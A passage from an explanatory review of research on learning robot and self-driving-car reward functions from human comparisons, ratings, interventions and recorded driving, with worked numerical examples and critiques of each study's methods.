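| Two identical drives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
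| The two drives in the earlier example | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.497 | 0.13 |
| Top speed with no gap, or lowest speed with the largest gap | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.500 | 0.47 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish the useless first question from the excellent third one, and it ranks the useful second question below both.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulators, driving and a robot tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people watching a real Fetch arm. In each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulators, they were also less likely to say they could not tell the options apart when answering these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them (p < 0.05).

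"Easy" here means that one option has a clearly higher reward, whatever weights the person has. Two drives can meet this condition and still be hard to compare if they differ in speed, distance and smoothness at once. Bıyık and colleagues also mention later research in which easy questions could mislead people into thinking that the robot had not learned something it had.

Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues use a model in which, if the threshold for noticing a difference is set to 1, people give this answer 46% of the time when the two rewards are the same and 22% of the time when they differ by 2. With simulated teachers, the extra option reduced wrong answers under both methods.

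### Which input to ask for first

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. Their proof is sound for a single question, but for a series it assumes that picking the best question each time produces the best series, which the paper says is not guaranteed. In simulations, asking for the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly. The argument also assumes that answering questions does not change how people demonstrate, but someone who has just watched 15 robot movements may have a clearer idea of what to show.

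The robot can decide when to stop asking questions by subtracting a penalty, such as the time needed to answer, from each question's information gain. If the result is negative for every available question, the robot should stop, because answers overlap in what they reveal and no later question can be expected to score higher. Bıyık and colleagues tested this rule only with simulated users.

### Asking how much better

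A plain choice does not show whether the person has a strong preference or a slight one. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the two buttons with a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer the second trajectory) to 1 (strongly prefer the first). In their model, the slider position ψ depends on the difference in reward:

ψ = [r(A) − r(B)] / (αδ), limited to between −1 and 1

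δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories. α, a number between 0 and 1, describes how readily the person uses the ends of the slider. Someone with an α of 0.5 pushes it all the way once the difference reaches half the maximum. The program estimates α along with the reward weights, since a slider at 0.5 could mean a large difference to a reserved person or a small one to an emphatic person.

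Without noise, a choice between A and B shows only which side of a boundary the reward weights lie on, while a slider answer short of either end places them on a particular surface. Real answers are much less exact. After trials with several people, the researchers set the standard deviation of the slider noise to 0.35, about a third of the distance from the middle of the slider to either end, compared with 0.1 in their main simulations.

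In two online studies, with 18 and 14 participants, a Fetch robot served a drink. Participants could care about which drink the robot brought, how fast it moved, how high it lifted the drink, which way a pan on the stove pointed, and whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it. After answering 10 questions of each kind, participants watched the robot's best trajectory under the learned reward and rated how well it matched their preferences.

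Rewards learned from the slider predicted people's answers to 10 further slider questions better than rewards learned from choices did (p < 0.001). But people did not rate the trajectories from the slider rewards significantly higher. They also found choices slightly easier than the slider (p < 0.01) and no less expressive.

The slider improved predictions of what people would say but did not measurably improve what the robot did for them. One likely reason is that the robot had only 120 trajectories to choose from, and many different weights would lead it to choose the same one. In the simulations, too, the slider improved the accuracy of the weights more than it improved the reward the robot earned.

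### Ratings on a scale of one's own

People can also rate trajectories one at a time, which lets them mark two trajectories as both bad. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced R4, a method that uses only the order of the ratings. R4 picks one trajectory at random from each rating level and ranks them by their total learned reward. It then adjusts the reward function to reduce the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. If a person rated three trajectories 0, 1 and 2 but the learned reward ranks them 1, 0 and 2, the error is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67.

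R4 does not assume that the step from "bad" to "okay" is as large as the step from "okay" to "good". An earlier method from 2024 pushed all clips with the same rating towards the same total reward. Kharyal and colleagues also show that when ratings are noisy, R4 fits the average rating a clip would receive. It can recover the right order despite many random rating errors, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

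Eight people rated short clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a simulated one-legged hopper, or both. They could use as many rating levels as they liked, and used from 4 to 12. Some gave a particular rating to only one clip. The researchers trained separate rewards on each person's ratings, using 100 ratings for each robot, and then trained policies on those rewards. R4 did much better than the 2024 method. The hopper, for example, averaged 1,410 points on the benchmark's own reward with R4, compared with 724 (p = 0.0055). Policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ones. The raters found the work undemanding, reporting an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

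People often gave different ratings to clips with similar benchmark rewards, which a simulated rater would not do. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have noticed something the benchmark leaves out. The study measured success by the benchmark's reward, so even sensible departures from the benchmark counted as mistakes, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Mistakes that a program can imitate

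Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed methods for learning from preferences had been tried with people other than their authors. The usual substitute is a scripted teacher. B-Pref, a benchmark published in 2021 by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, made these teachers less perfect:

| Scripted teacher | How it answers |
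|---|---|
| Stochastic | Follows the noisily rational model, so most errors occur when the rewards are close |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, however obvious the right one is |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to what happens near the end of a clip |

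The myopic teacher multiplies the reward t steps before the end by γᵗ. If γ is 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip gets less than 1% of the last step's weight.

The stochastic and mistaken teachers affect learning very differently. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested both on a simulated robot that presses a button. Their method starts with a rough reward, such as one for moving the hand towards the button, and uses comparisons only to learn a correction to it. The table gives success rates as percentages.

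| Starting reward | Stochastic teacher | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Written by hand | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Written by a language model | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The results in the first column came from a different underlying algorithm and less training, so they aren't directly comparable with the other two columns. But the fall from 10% to 15% is steep for every starting reward. A likely cause is that a single wrong answer to an obvious question can outweigh many right ones, which is also why a high β is risky. If real people sometimes press the wrong key without looking, the mistaken teacher is the more realistic of the two.

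All five teachers still judge clips by the same known reward, so they don't disagree about what is good or consider anything the reward leaves out.

### Human and scripted labels side by side

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared human and scripted labels on the same tasks. Their method needs only 10 labelled pairs of clips. A video model measures how similar each unlabelled clip is to the labelled ones, and the method uses these similarities to guess the preferences for at least 10,000 more pairs. It then trains a reward function on all of them, uses it to score recorded behaviour, and trains a policy on the scored behaviour.

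The human labels for the two walking and hopping robots came from an earlier dataset, and four people with no robotics background labelled the four arm tasks. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The table's last column comes from a separate check in the same paper, in which the researchers trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere.

| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
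|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, data from a partly trained robot | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, half expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The two Walker rows account for the whole gap. On the other five tasks, human labels did slightly better on average, at 75.6 compared with 75.2. In the third row, the reward learned from people did worse than a reward of zero. A policy can score 100.7 there with that zero reward because the training method keeps it close to the recorded behaviour, half of which came from an expert.

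In the zero-reward column, a reward with no information already scores 54.2. Scripted labels raised the score by 24.4 points, to 78.6. Human labels raised it by 3.1 points less, losing about an eighth of that gain.

With only 10 labels, one odd answer is a tenth of the evidence, and the program spreads its influence to thousands of other pairs. This could explain a large drop on one task, although Luu and colleagues do not test it. Their comparison also gives only one score per task, so it cannot show how much the four labellers disagreed.

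The average leaves out an eighth dataset, which also used the hopping robot. Luu and colleagues used only human labels for it, because none of the methods they tried had worked with scripted labels, even a large number of them. Their method scored 91.1 with 10 human labels. They don't explain why the scripted labels failed. One possibility is that the benchmark rewards forward movement, so a clip of the robot lunging forward and about to fall can earn more reward than a clip of steady hopping, whereas a person can see the fall coming. If so, the people were right to disagree with the benchmark's reward, and the average excludes the case where their judgement helped most.

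Luu and colleagues also tested human labels on a real Sawyer arm, using recordings in which about half the attempts had failed. After a person compared five pairs of clips, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts. It succeeded five times with a reward trained on those five pairs alone, and twice with behaviour cloning.

### What people see when they judge

In some studies, people's labels resemble scripted ones partly because of the instructions or the interface. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to answer 400 questions about a simulated arm opening a window. The screen showed two clips, each with its total reward printed above it. The researchers meant this number only as a rough guide, since people do not judge by total reward alone. But the interface asked volunteers to avoid ties, and those who were unsure could choose the clip with the higher number. With these labels,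 the method that started from a rough reward learned faster than one that used comparisons alone. This is useful evidence about the method, but weak evidence about how people would label clips without seeing a score.

Kharyal and colleagues told people what to look for but did not show them a score. For the reaching arm, they told people to prefer slow, controlled movements to fast ones, and staying at the target to touching it and leaving. People could skip any clip they were unsure about. In the slider studies and the study of easy questions, people stated their preferences for individual features before they began, to help them answer consistently.

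People need some guidance, because they cannot judge how well a robot is doing without knowing what it is supposed to do. But guidance also removes much of the variation that a robot would encounter in someone's home, so the gaps between human and scripted labels may not be as small there.

### Teachers who want different things

When people disagree because they want different things, pooling their labels produces a reward that may suit none of them. Training a separate reward for each person avoids this, but each reward is then trained on very few labels. It also produces a separate policy for each person, and for a device such as a powered exoskeleton, someone has to check every policy for safety.

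Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise. The company that supplies the robot decides how many policies it can afford to check, and the program sorts users into that number of groups, with one reward for each. Each user labels a few clips as good or bad. The program then alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels.
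2. It retrains each group's reward on the labels of its members.

Suppose a user's three labels have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 under the hurried group's reward, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 under the cautious group's reward. Multiplying the probabilities within each group gives 0.504 and 0.072. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to the hurried group is 87.5%.

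A group with only two or three members could get a reward that fits their labelling mistakes. To prevent this, every user's labels also count a little towards the other groups. The program also learns a compact description of the robot's movements from everyone's recordings before it uses any labels, so labelling errors cannot distort that description.

When labels were few and noisy, the resulting policies scored better on three measures of group welfare than either one shared policy or individual policies. The researchers used four simulated walking and running robots and artificial labelling noise. The tests do not show whether real users fall into a few clear groups.

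Good-or-bad labels could also lead the program to put people who want the same thing in different groups. A strict person may call most clips bad and a lenient person may call most of them good, even if both would rank the clips in the same order. The program then needs different rewards to explain their labels. Participants in the R4 study chose from 4 to 12 rating levels for the same kind of task, so people seem to differ in how they use a scale as well as in what they like.

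## How people judge a self-driving car

Designers who train a car on someone's driving usually assume that the person wants to be driven the same way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption in a simulator and found that people tended to prefer a more cautious style than their own.

### Own style and preferred style

The participants were 15 students with an average of about five and a half years' driving experience. In the first session they drove a 9.6-mile route with lane changes, merges and junctions. They returned later and rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four styles: their own recorded drive, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive drive recorded by the researchers. Participants did not know that one of the drives was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed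 the steering to hide this, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky movements.

The passengers rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu and colleagues also scored how defensive each drive was, using measures such as the gap to the car in front, braking distance and speed at junctions.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four test tasks, and overall the preferred drives were more defensive than participants' own (p = 0.012). The difference was significant in only two tasks. In another task, where a slow car forced a lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than participants' own driving. Several had left more room than the defensive car did, and one of them complained about a recording of their own drive that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would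 have probably".

People were poor at recognising their own driving style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to pick out their own drive from four, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. The defensiveness of the drive they thought was most like their own correlated weakly with that of their real drive (r = 0.40), but strongly with that of the drive they preferred (r = 0.86). Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The strong correlation could also arise because people assume that a ride they enjoy resembles their own driving.

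The evidence that people prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do is modest. The test treated about 60 choices from 15 people as independent observations, which probably makes the p-value too small. Some participants also said the simulator's steering was too sensitive and its brakes too weak, and the smoothing corrected only sideways movement on the expressway. Some people may therefore have rejected their clumsy braking in the simulator rather than their driving style.

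Later simulator studies give mixed evidence on whether people prefer their own driving style. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most people preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. Many misjudged which style was theirs and gave their own a mediocre rating. *MAVERIC* (2023) found that people's preferred style was related to their own driving, but also to their personality and how similar the car's driving seemed to theirs. The MAVERIC system therefore learns a person's style and then makes it more or less aggressive.

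The reason the two styles differ matters for inverse reinforcement learning. A driver may want a large gap but fail to keep it through inattention, and a better model of the driver's errors would then help. But people may also want different things as drivers and as passengers. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. If preferences do differ in this way, even a perfect model of the driver's errors would recover the reward the person has as a driver. That reward would predict their driving well, but a car that followed it would still give them an uncomfortable ride.

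### Three ways to read one comparison

Designers can instead ask passengers to compare recorded drives, but they then need to know what the passengers are judging. Researchers usually assume that people add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this leaves out the car's situation at the start and end of each clip. In one of their example clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops just before the crash, so the car has lost no reward yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

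Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)], summing over every step of the clip

V\*(s) is the total reward a perfect driver could expect from state s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a in state s and then driving perfectly. Perfect decisions add zero to the regret, and every mistake adds a positive amount. The comparison formula stays the same, but with negative regret in place of reward.

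A passenger who doubts the car's abilities may not imagine perfect driving after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore replace the perfect driver with the one the judge expects the car to become after training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A clip's score is then

Σ [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)], summing over every step of the clip

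where π is the policy that the judge believes the car will follow. If the judge expects perfect driving, this is the regret model again.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer road inland. Suppose the cliff road takes 4 minutes and the inland road takes 10. The car loses 1 point for each minute and 100 points for going over the edge. A judge compares two clips, one of the first 2 minutes on each road, and believes this car has a 10% chance of going over the edge near the end of the cliff road.

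| What the judge counts | Cliff road | Inland road | Chance of choosing the cliff road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Reward in the clip, then perfect driving (regret model) | −2 − 2 = −4 | −2 − 8 = −10 | 0.998 |
| Reward in the clip, then the driving the judge expects (belief model) | −2 − 12 = −14 | −2 − 8 = −10 | 0.02 |

Both clips start from the same place, so the differences between these totals equal the differences in regret or in the belief-based score. Under the belief model, the judge would switch to the cliff road if the risk of going over the edge were below 6%.

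A program that uses the wrong model will misinterpret the judge's choice. If the judge chooses the inland road because the car seems clumsy, a program using the regret model may infer that the judge dislikes cliff roads or doesn't mind long journeys. The car could then take the detour even after it has learned to drive well. If the judge chooses the cliff road because they expect perfect driving, a clumsy car may learn to take a road it cannot handle.

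The belief model leaves out a judge's doubt about whether the car could repeat the drive. In a predictable world, the model's score depends only on the reward in the clip and the values of the states where the clip starts and ends. If both clips ran to the destination, the score would favour the cliff road by 6 points even for a judge who had this doubt, and all three models would agree. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes the same agreement between the regret and summed-reward models.

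Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons based on summed reward can leave out information the car needs. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step never changes a comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change which decisions are best, and therefore the regret. For example, if the car gained a point each minute instead of losing one, the two clips would still have equal totals, but the best plan would be never to arrive. With unlimited answers that follow the regret model, a program can always find a reward whose best policies are the right ones.

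Knox and colleagues tested whether the regret model or the summed-reward model describes people better by asking online workers to compare clips of a delivery vehicle in a grid world. The regret model predicted their answers better, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. But the grid was fully predictable, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in traffic. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes the summed-reward model as appealing, because it makes learning simpler and so much research builds on it.

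### Can a crash video change people's answers?

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about a car's abilities affect how they judge it. They collected answers from 259 people about videos made in CARLA, a driving simulator, and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another first watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no introductory video.

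Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, and both clips in a pair showed the same route for the same length of time. In one clip the car made faster progress in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake, and in the other it drove more cautiously. For example, the car overtook a slow vehicle on a single-lane road in one clip and stayed behind the vehicle in the other.

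Quality checks left 146 people, and the researchers dropped eight of them at random to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, ignoring ties.

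The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from the crash group (p = 0.229) or the safe group (p = 0.847). The study therefore can't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe drive made them bolder, or both.

The exclusions make the result harder to interpret. To pass the attention checks, people had to strongly prefer normal driving over both hitting a guardrail and running a red light, and be extremely confident in those answers. These checks removed 113 of the 259 people. The main analysis then used only the remaining people's extremely confident answers. Dandekar and colleagues defend this by saying that, in their experience, low confidence in online surveys often reflects rushed or inattentive answers.

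Filtering answers by confidence is a reasonable way to remove people who were not watching. But the introductory video may have affected people's confidence, which they reported after watching it. Someone who has just seen a crash may feel certain about the cautious clip in one pair and unsure about another pair, so the filter could keep different questions in different groups. It also removes answers from people who were unsure because the choice was close, which real training labels would include. The effect across all the answers could be larger or smaller than the reported one.

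Some evidence suggests that the videos changed beliefs about the car itself. The researchers asked both video groups which skills the car should learn, then used GPT-4 to rate how safe each reply made the car sound. The ratings were lower in the crash group. But a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. Showing another group a crash involving a different car would have helped separate these explanations.

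Dandekar and colleagues did not train a car on these human labels, so the study does not show that more accurate beliefs lead to better driving. Their evidence that more accurate beliefs help comes from a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs, where a scripted teacher judged an agent's paths. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the teacher judged the paths using a belief about that share, which could be right or wrong.

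| Agent's random moves | Average reward, teacher assumes no random moves | Average reward, teacher assumes the right share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

A teacher who expected perfect behaviour from a clumsy agent taught it to walk beside the cliffs, and it often fell off. But at 10%, expecting perfection worked better than having an accurate belief.

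The researchers suggest showing people recent recordings of the car before asking for their preferences. The recordings need to be representative, since a company could hide the car's failures to make people prefer bolder driving. The answers could also go out of date, because the caution people prefer when a car drives poorly may be excessive once it improves.

### Racing styles from lap times and expert rankings

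Some preference labels for driving come from a computer program rather than from passengers or other people. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to drive fast, aggressively or timidly. For the fast style, a program compared pairs of laps by the game's built-in drivers and always labelled the shorter lap time as better, which produced 1,429 labelled pairs.

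For the aggressive and timid styles, experts watched videos of 79 races without seeing any statistics. They ranked races by the same car from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 ranked pairs. The experts were judging driving style, so their rankings do not show how anyone would want to be driven.

The researchers kept most of the reward fixed and learned only one or two weights. They did so by maximising a smooth version of the trajectory alignment coefficient, a measure of how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. When the label prefers A to B, the loss is

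1 − tanh(r(A) − r(B))

Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so a label that strongly contradicts the current reward has little influence. If the reward puts B ahead by 3 points, a label preferring A pulls the difference back towards A with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.95 under the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability from the comparison formula. The new loss therefore limits the damage from a wrong answer, but it may also give little weight to a correct answer based on something the features leave out.

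For the fast style, the standard reward gave progress along the track a weight of 1. The usual loss lowered this weight to about 0.5, while the new loss raised it to about 7. Laps averaged 276.0 seconds with the standard reward, 277.7 with the usual loss and 270.7 with the new loss.

The table shows average counts per race for the other two styles.

| Style and measure | Standard reward | Usual loss | New loss |
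|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive: collisions | 9.3 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Aggressive: times off the track | 3.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Aggressive: overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Timid: collisions | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Timid: times off the track | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Timid: overtaking attempts | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The new loss produced the clearest difference between the styles. But the aggressive cars mainly hit other cars and left the track more often; they did not try to overtake more than cars with the standard reward did. Their learned reward gave overtaking a higher weight and almost removed the penalty for collisions.

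Part of the difference between styles arises because the researchers tested the saved policies from each training run that best showed the intended style. The standard reward had no style to learn, but this selection alone made its policies differ, with 9.3 collisions in the aggressive comparison and 4.4 in the timid one. The researchers selected policies the same way for all three methods, so comparisons within a row are fairer than comparisons between styles.

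The rewards for timid driving also agreed poorly with the labels. With the new loss, they scored about −0.27 for alignment on a scale from −1 to 1, so they contradicted more labels than they matched. Training had reduced the weight on overtaking to zero, the lowest value allowed, and the researchers had fixed most of the other weights, so perhaps no reward within these limits could match the rankings well. The cars still drove timidly, which shows that a reward can produce the intended behaviour without capturing the judgements behind it.

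### Taking over before the car goes wrong

A person supervising a car can also show disapproval by taking the controls. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) asked five students with driving licences and video-game experience to supervise a car as it learned to drive through heavy simulated traffic. The students took over with a gamepad when the car seemed about to do something unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted.

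The screen showed where the car would go over the next second if it kept repeating its current action. This partly addresses the problem of mistaken beliefs, because the supervisors did not have to guess what the car would do next. But the forecast covered only one second and did not show how the car's actions might change.

Suppose the car is heading for a parked van and the supervisor steers left. The program does the following:

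1. It records the supervisor's action, a_H, and the action that the car had proposed, a_C.
2. It predicts the car's next four states if the car had carried on with its own action, which covers 0.4 seconds.
3. It assumes that the supervisor would prefer a_H to a_C in the current state and in all four predicted ones.
4. It adjusts the car's policy to make a_H more likely than a_C in those states.

For each state s, the loss in the last step is

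−log σ(β log π(a_H | s) − β log π(a_C | s)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the comparison formula with the logarithm of an action's probability in place of its reward. The method therefore trains a policy directly, without learning a reward function. A second loss term trains the car to copy the supervisor's actions.

Looking further ahead covers more of the dangerous states that the car might reach, but the correction becomes less reliable. Steering left avoids the van now but might take the car off the road a second later. In tests of how far ahead to look, four steps worked best.

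The car trained for 10,000 steps, or 12 minutes, with a human supervisor in control for 2,900 of the steps. It then reached its destination in 76% of test drives. The best other method succeeded in 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control, while human drivers succeeded in 95%. In a separate test with a program as the supervisor, removing the preference term and keeping only the copying cut the success rate from 81% to 42%.

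Cai and colleagues told the supervisors to put safety first and then guide the car towards their own driving preferences. However, the reported results cover success, distance completed and the simulator's own reward, so they do not show whether the car learned any supervisor's preferred style.

The method also assumes that supervisors always know the right correction and make it accurately. If a supervisor steers too late or too far, as some people did in the MIND MELD experiments, the car would learn the mistake in the four predicted states as well as the current one.

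## Rewards fitted to recorded human driving

Most recorded driving comes from people making ordinary trips, unlike the supervisors who taught a car by taking over its controls and knew that it was learning from them. Cameras above a motorway can record thousands of ordinary drivers, far more than a simulator study could recruit, and their mistakes have real consequences. But researchers did not give these drivers a goal or ask them afterwards what they had wanted.

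### Matching average features

A common way to fit a reward to such recordings is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like the method of Abbeel and Ng, it looks for behaviour with the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. Many different mixtures of paths have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the paths as evenly as those averages allow. For predictable surroundings, the result is the noisily rational model of demonstrations, with β absorbed into the weights. To make the recorded paths as probable as possible, the program repeatedly moves the weights in the direction

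φ(recorded path) − Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ), summing over every possible path ξ

P(ξ) is the probability the model gives to path ξ, so this is the difference between the features of the driver's actual path and the features expected under the model. The weights stop changing when this difference averages zero over all the recordings.

A real car has too many possible paths to sum over exactly, so *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) and several later studies use a limited number of sampled paths instead.

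### One step of learning, with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a driver is stuck behind a lorry and the program samples three paths. The features are speed and how hard the driver forces others to brake, both scaled from 0 to 1. In the recording, the driver waited for a large gap and then changed lanes.

| Path | Speed | Braking forced on others | Probability before | Probability after one step |
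|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Cut into a small gap | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Wait, then change lanes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

With both weights at zero, the model's expected values are 0.63 for average speed and 0.23 for average forced braking. The driver's values were 0.7 and 0.1, so the differences are about 0.067 and −0.133. With a step size of 15, the new weights are 1 for speed and −2 for forced braking, which make the recorded path the most probable.

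If this were the only recording, the weights would keep growing and the model would assign that path an ever higher probability. Researchers therefore use many recordings and usually penalize large weights.

The result also depends on which paths the program samples. If it had left out the small gap, the model's expected speed would have been 0.5 and its expected forced braking 0.05. The driver exceeded both, so the same step would have given forced braking a positive weight, as though the driver enjoyed making others brake. Freedman and colleagues found the same danger in grid worlds, where a program with the wrong list of options could learn the opposite of the truth.

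### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to choices of route, not to steering or braking. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy. They then used a fifth of the remaining trips to fit a single reward for all the drivers, and tested it on the other 7,403.

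The road map had more than 300,000 segments. The 22 features counted the miles driven on each kind of road and the turns of each kind. The program predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Costs learned from choices at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
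| Maximum-entropy IRL on whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences among roads and turns. Modelling whole routes added about one percentage point. It might help because the junction-by-junction model can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. If three routes are equally good but two share their first road, that model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas maximum-entropy IRL gives each a third.

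In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same four researchers used data from taxi drivers to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of an unfinished trip. A system that warns drivers of congestion ahead needs only these predictions, whether a driver takes a road because it is pleasant, because it is familiar or because the passenger asked for it. But a car that plans its own routes with the learned reward would treat all three reasons as a preference for that kind of road.

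### A minute of motorway per driver

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted rewards to individual drivers on US Highway 101. The recordings covered 640 metres of road from 7:50 to 8:05 a.m. The researchers picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and cut each one's drive of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 clips of five seconds.

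For each clip, the program generated about 30 smooth paths by combining 11 target speeds with staying in lane or moving left or right. It scored them on eight features:

- speed
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly forward acceleration changes)
- closeness to the car in front and to the car behind
- collisions, with a fixed weight of −10
- the braking forced on other drivers

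The program learned from 35 of the clips and tried to predict the other 15. The researchers measured how far its prediction was from the car's real position after five seconds.

| Model | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 |
| Standard car-following and lane-changing rules | 4.50 |
| Constant speed | 4.99 |

The comparison is tilted toward the learned rewards, because their error is that of the best of the three most probable paths, while the other two models each predicted only one. The personal rewards had a further advantage. Fifty five-second clips from a drive of about a minute must overlap, and the researchers chose the test clips at random, so most of them shared about four seconds with a training clip. The shared reward came from 150 clips of 20 vehicles, so it lacked this advantage for most drivers.

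The program also had access to the surrounding cars' future movements, because it replayed their recorded paths and changed them only when the driver's path got in their way. When it had to predict those movements, the error rose to 2.32 metres with personal rewards and 2.72 metres with the shared reward.

When the other cars stuck to their recorded paths instead of reacting to the driver, the shared reward fitted the training clips slightly better, but its test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. Huang and colleagues suggest that some sampled lane changes then looked like crashes, although in real traffic the other driver would have slowed down. Treating those lane changes as crashes has much the same effect as leaving the small gap out of the invented example.

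Removing the feature for forced braking raised the shared reward's test error even more, to 3.41 metres. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers are considerate. But a driver who makes the car behind brake hard also risks being hit, so fear of a collision would produce the same result.

Huang and colleagues warn that their reward only ranks the paths their program generates, and may not work as the goal for a car that learns by trial and error. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes a practical case of this problem. Its fitted weights gave a typical probability of 3.5% to the path closest to the driver's, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% for chance. But the researchers fitted the weights one instant at a time, so the fit did not account for faults that build up, such as two vehicles swapping sides or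 spinning in place. They changed several of the weights before using them to plan.

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) criticises maximum-entropy methods because they learn costs only indirectly and often have to plan repeatedly during training. Its own method learns from collision risk and road edges as well as from human driving, so its costs reflect more than what drivers seem to want.

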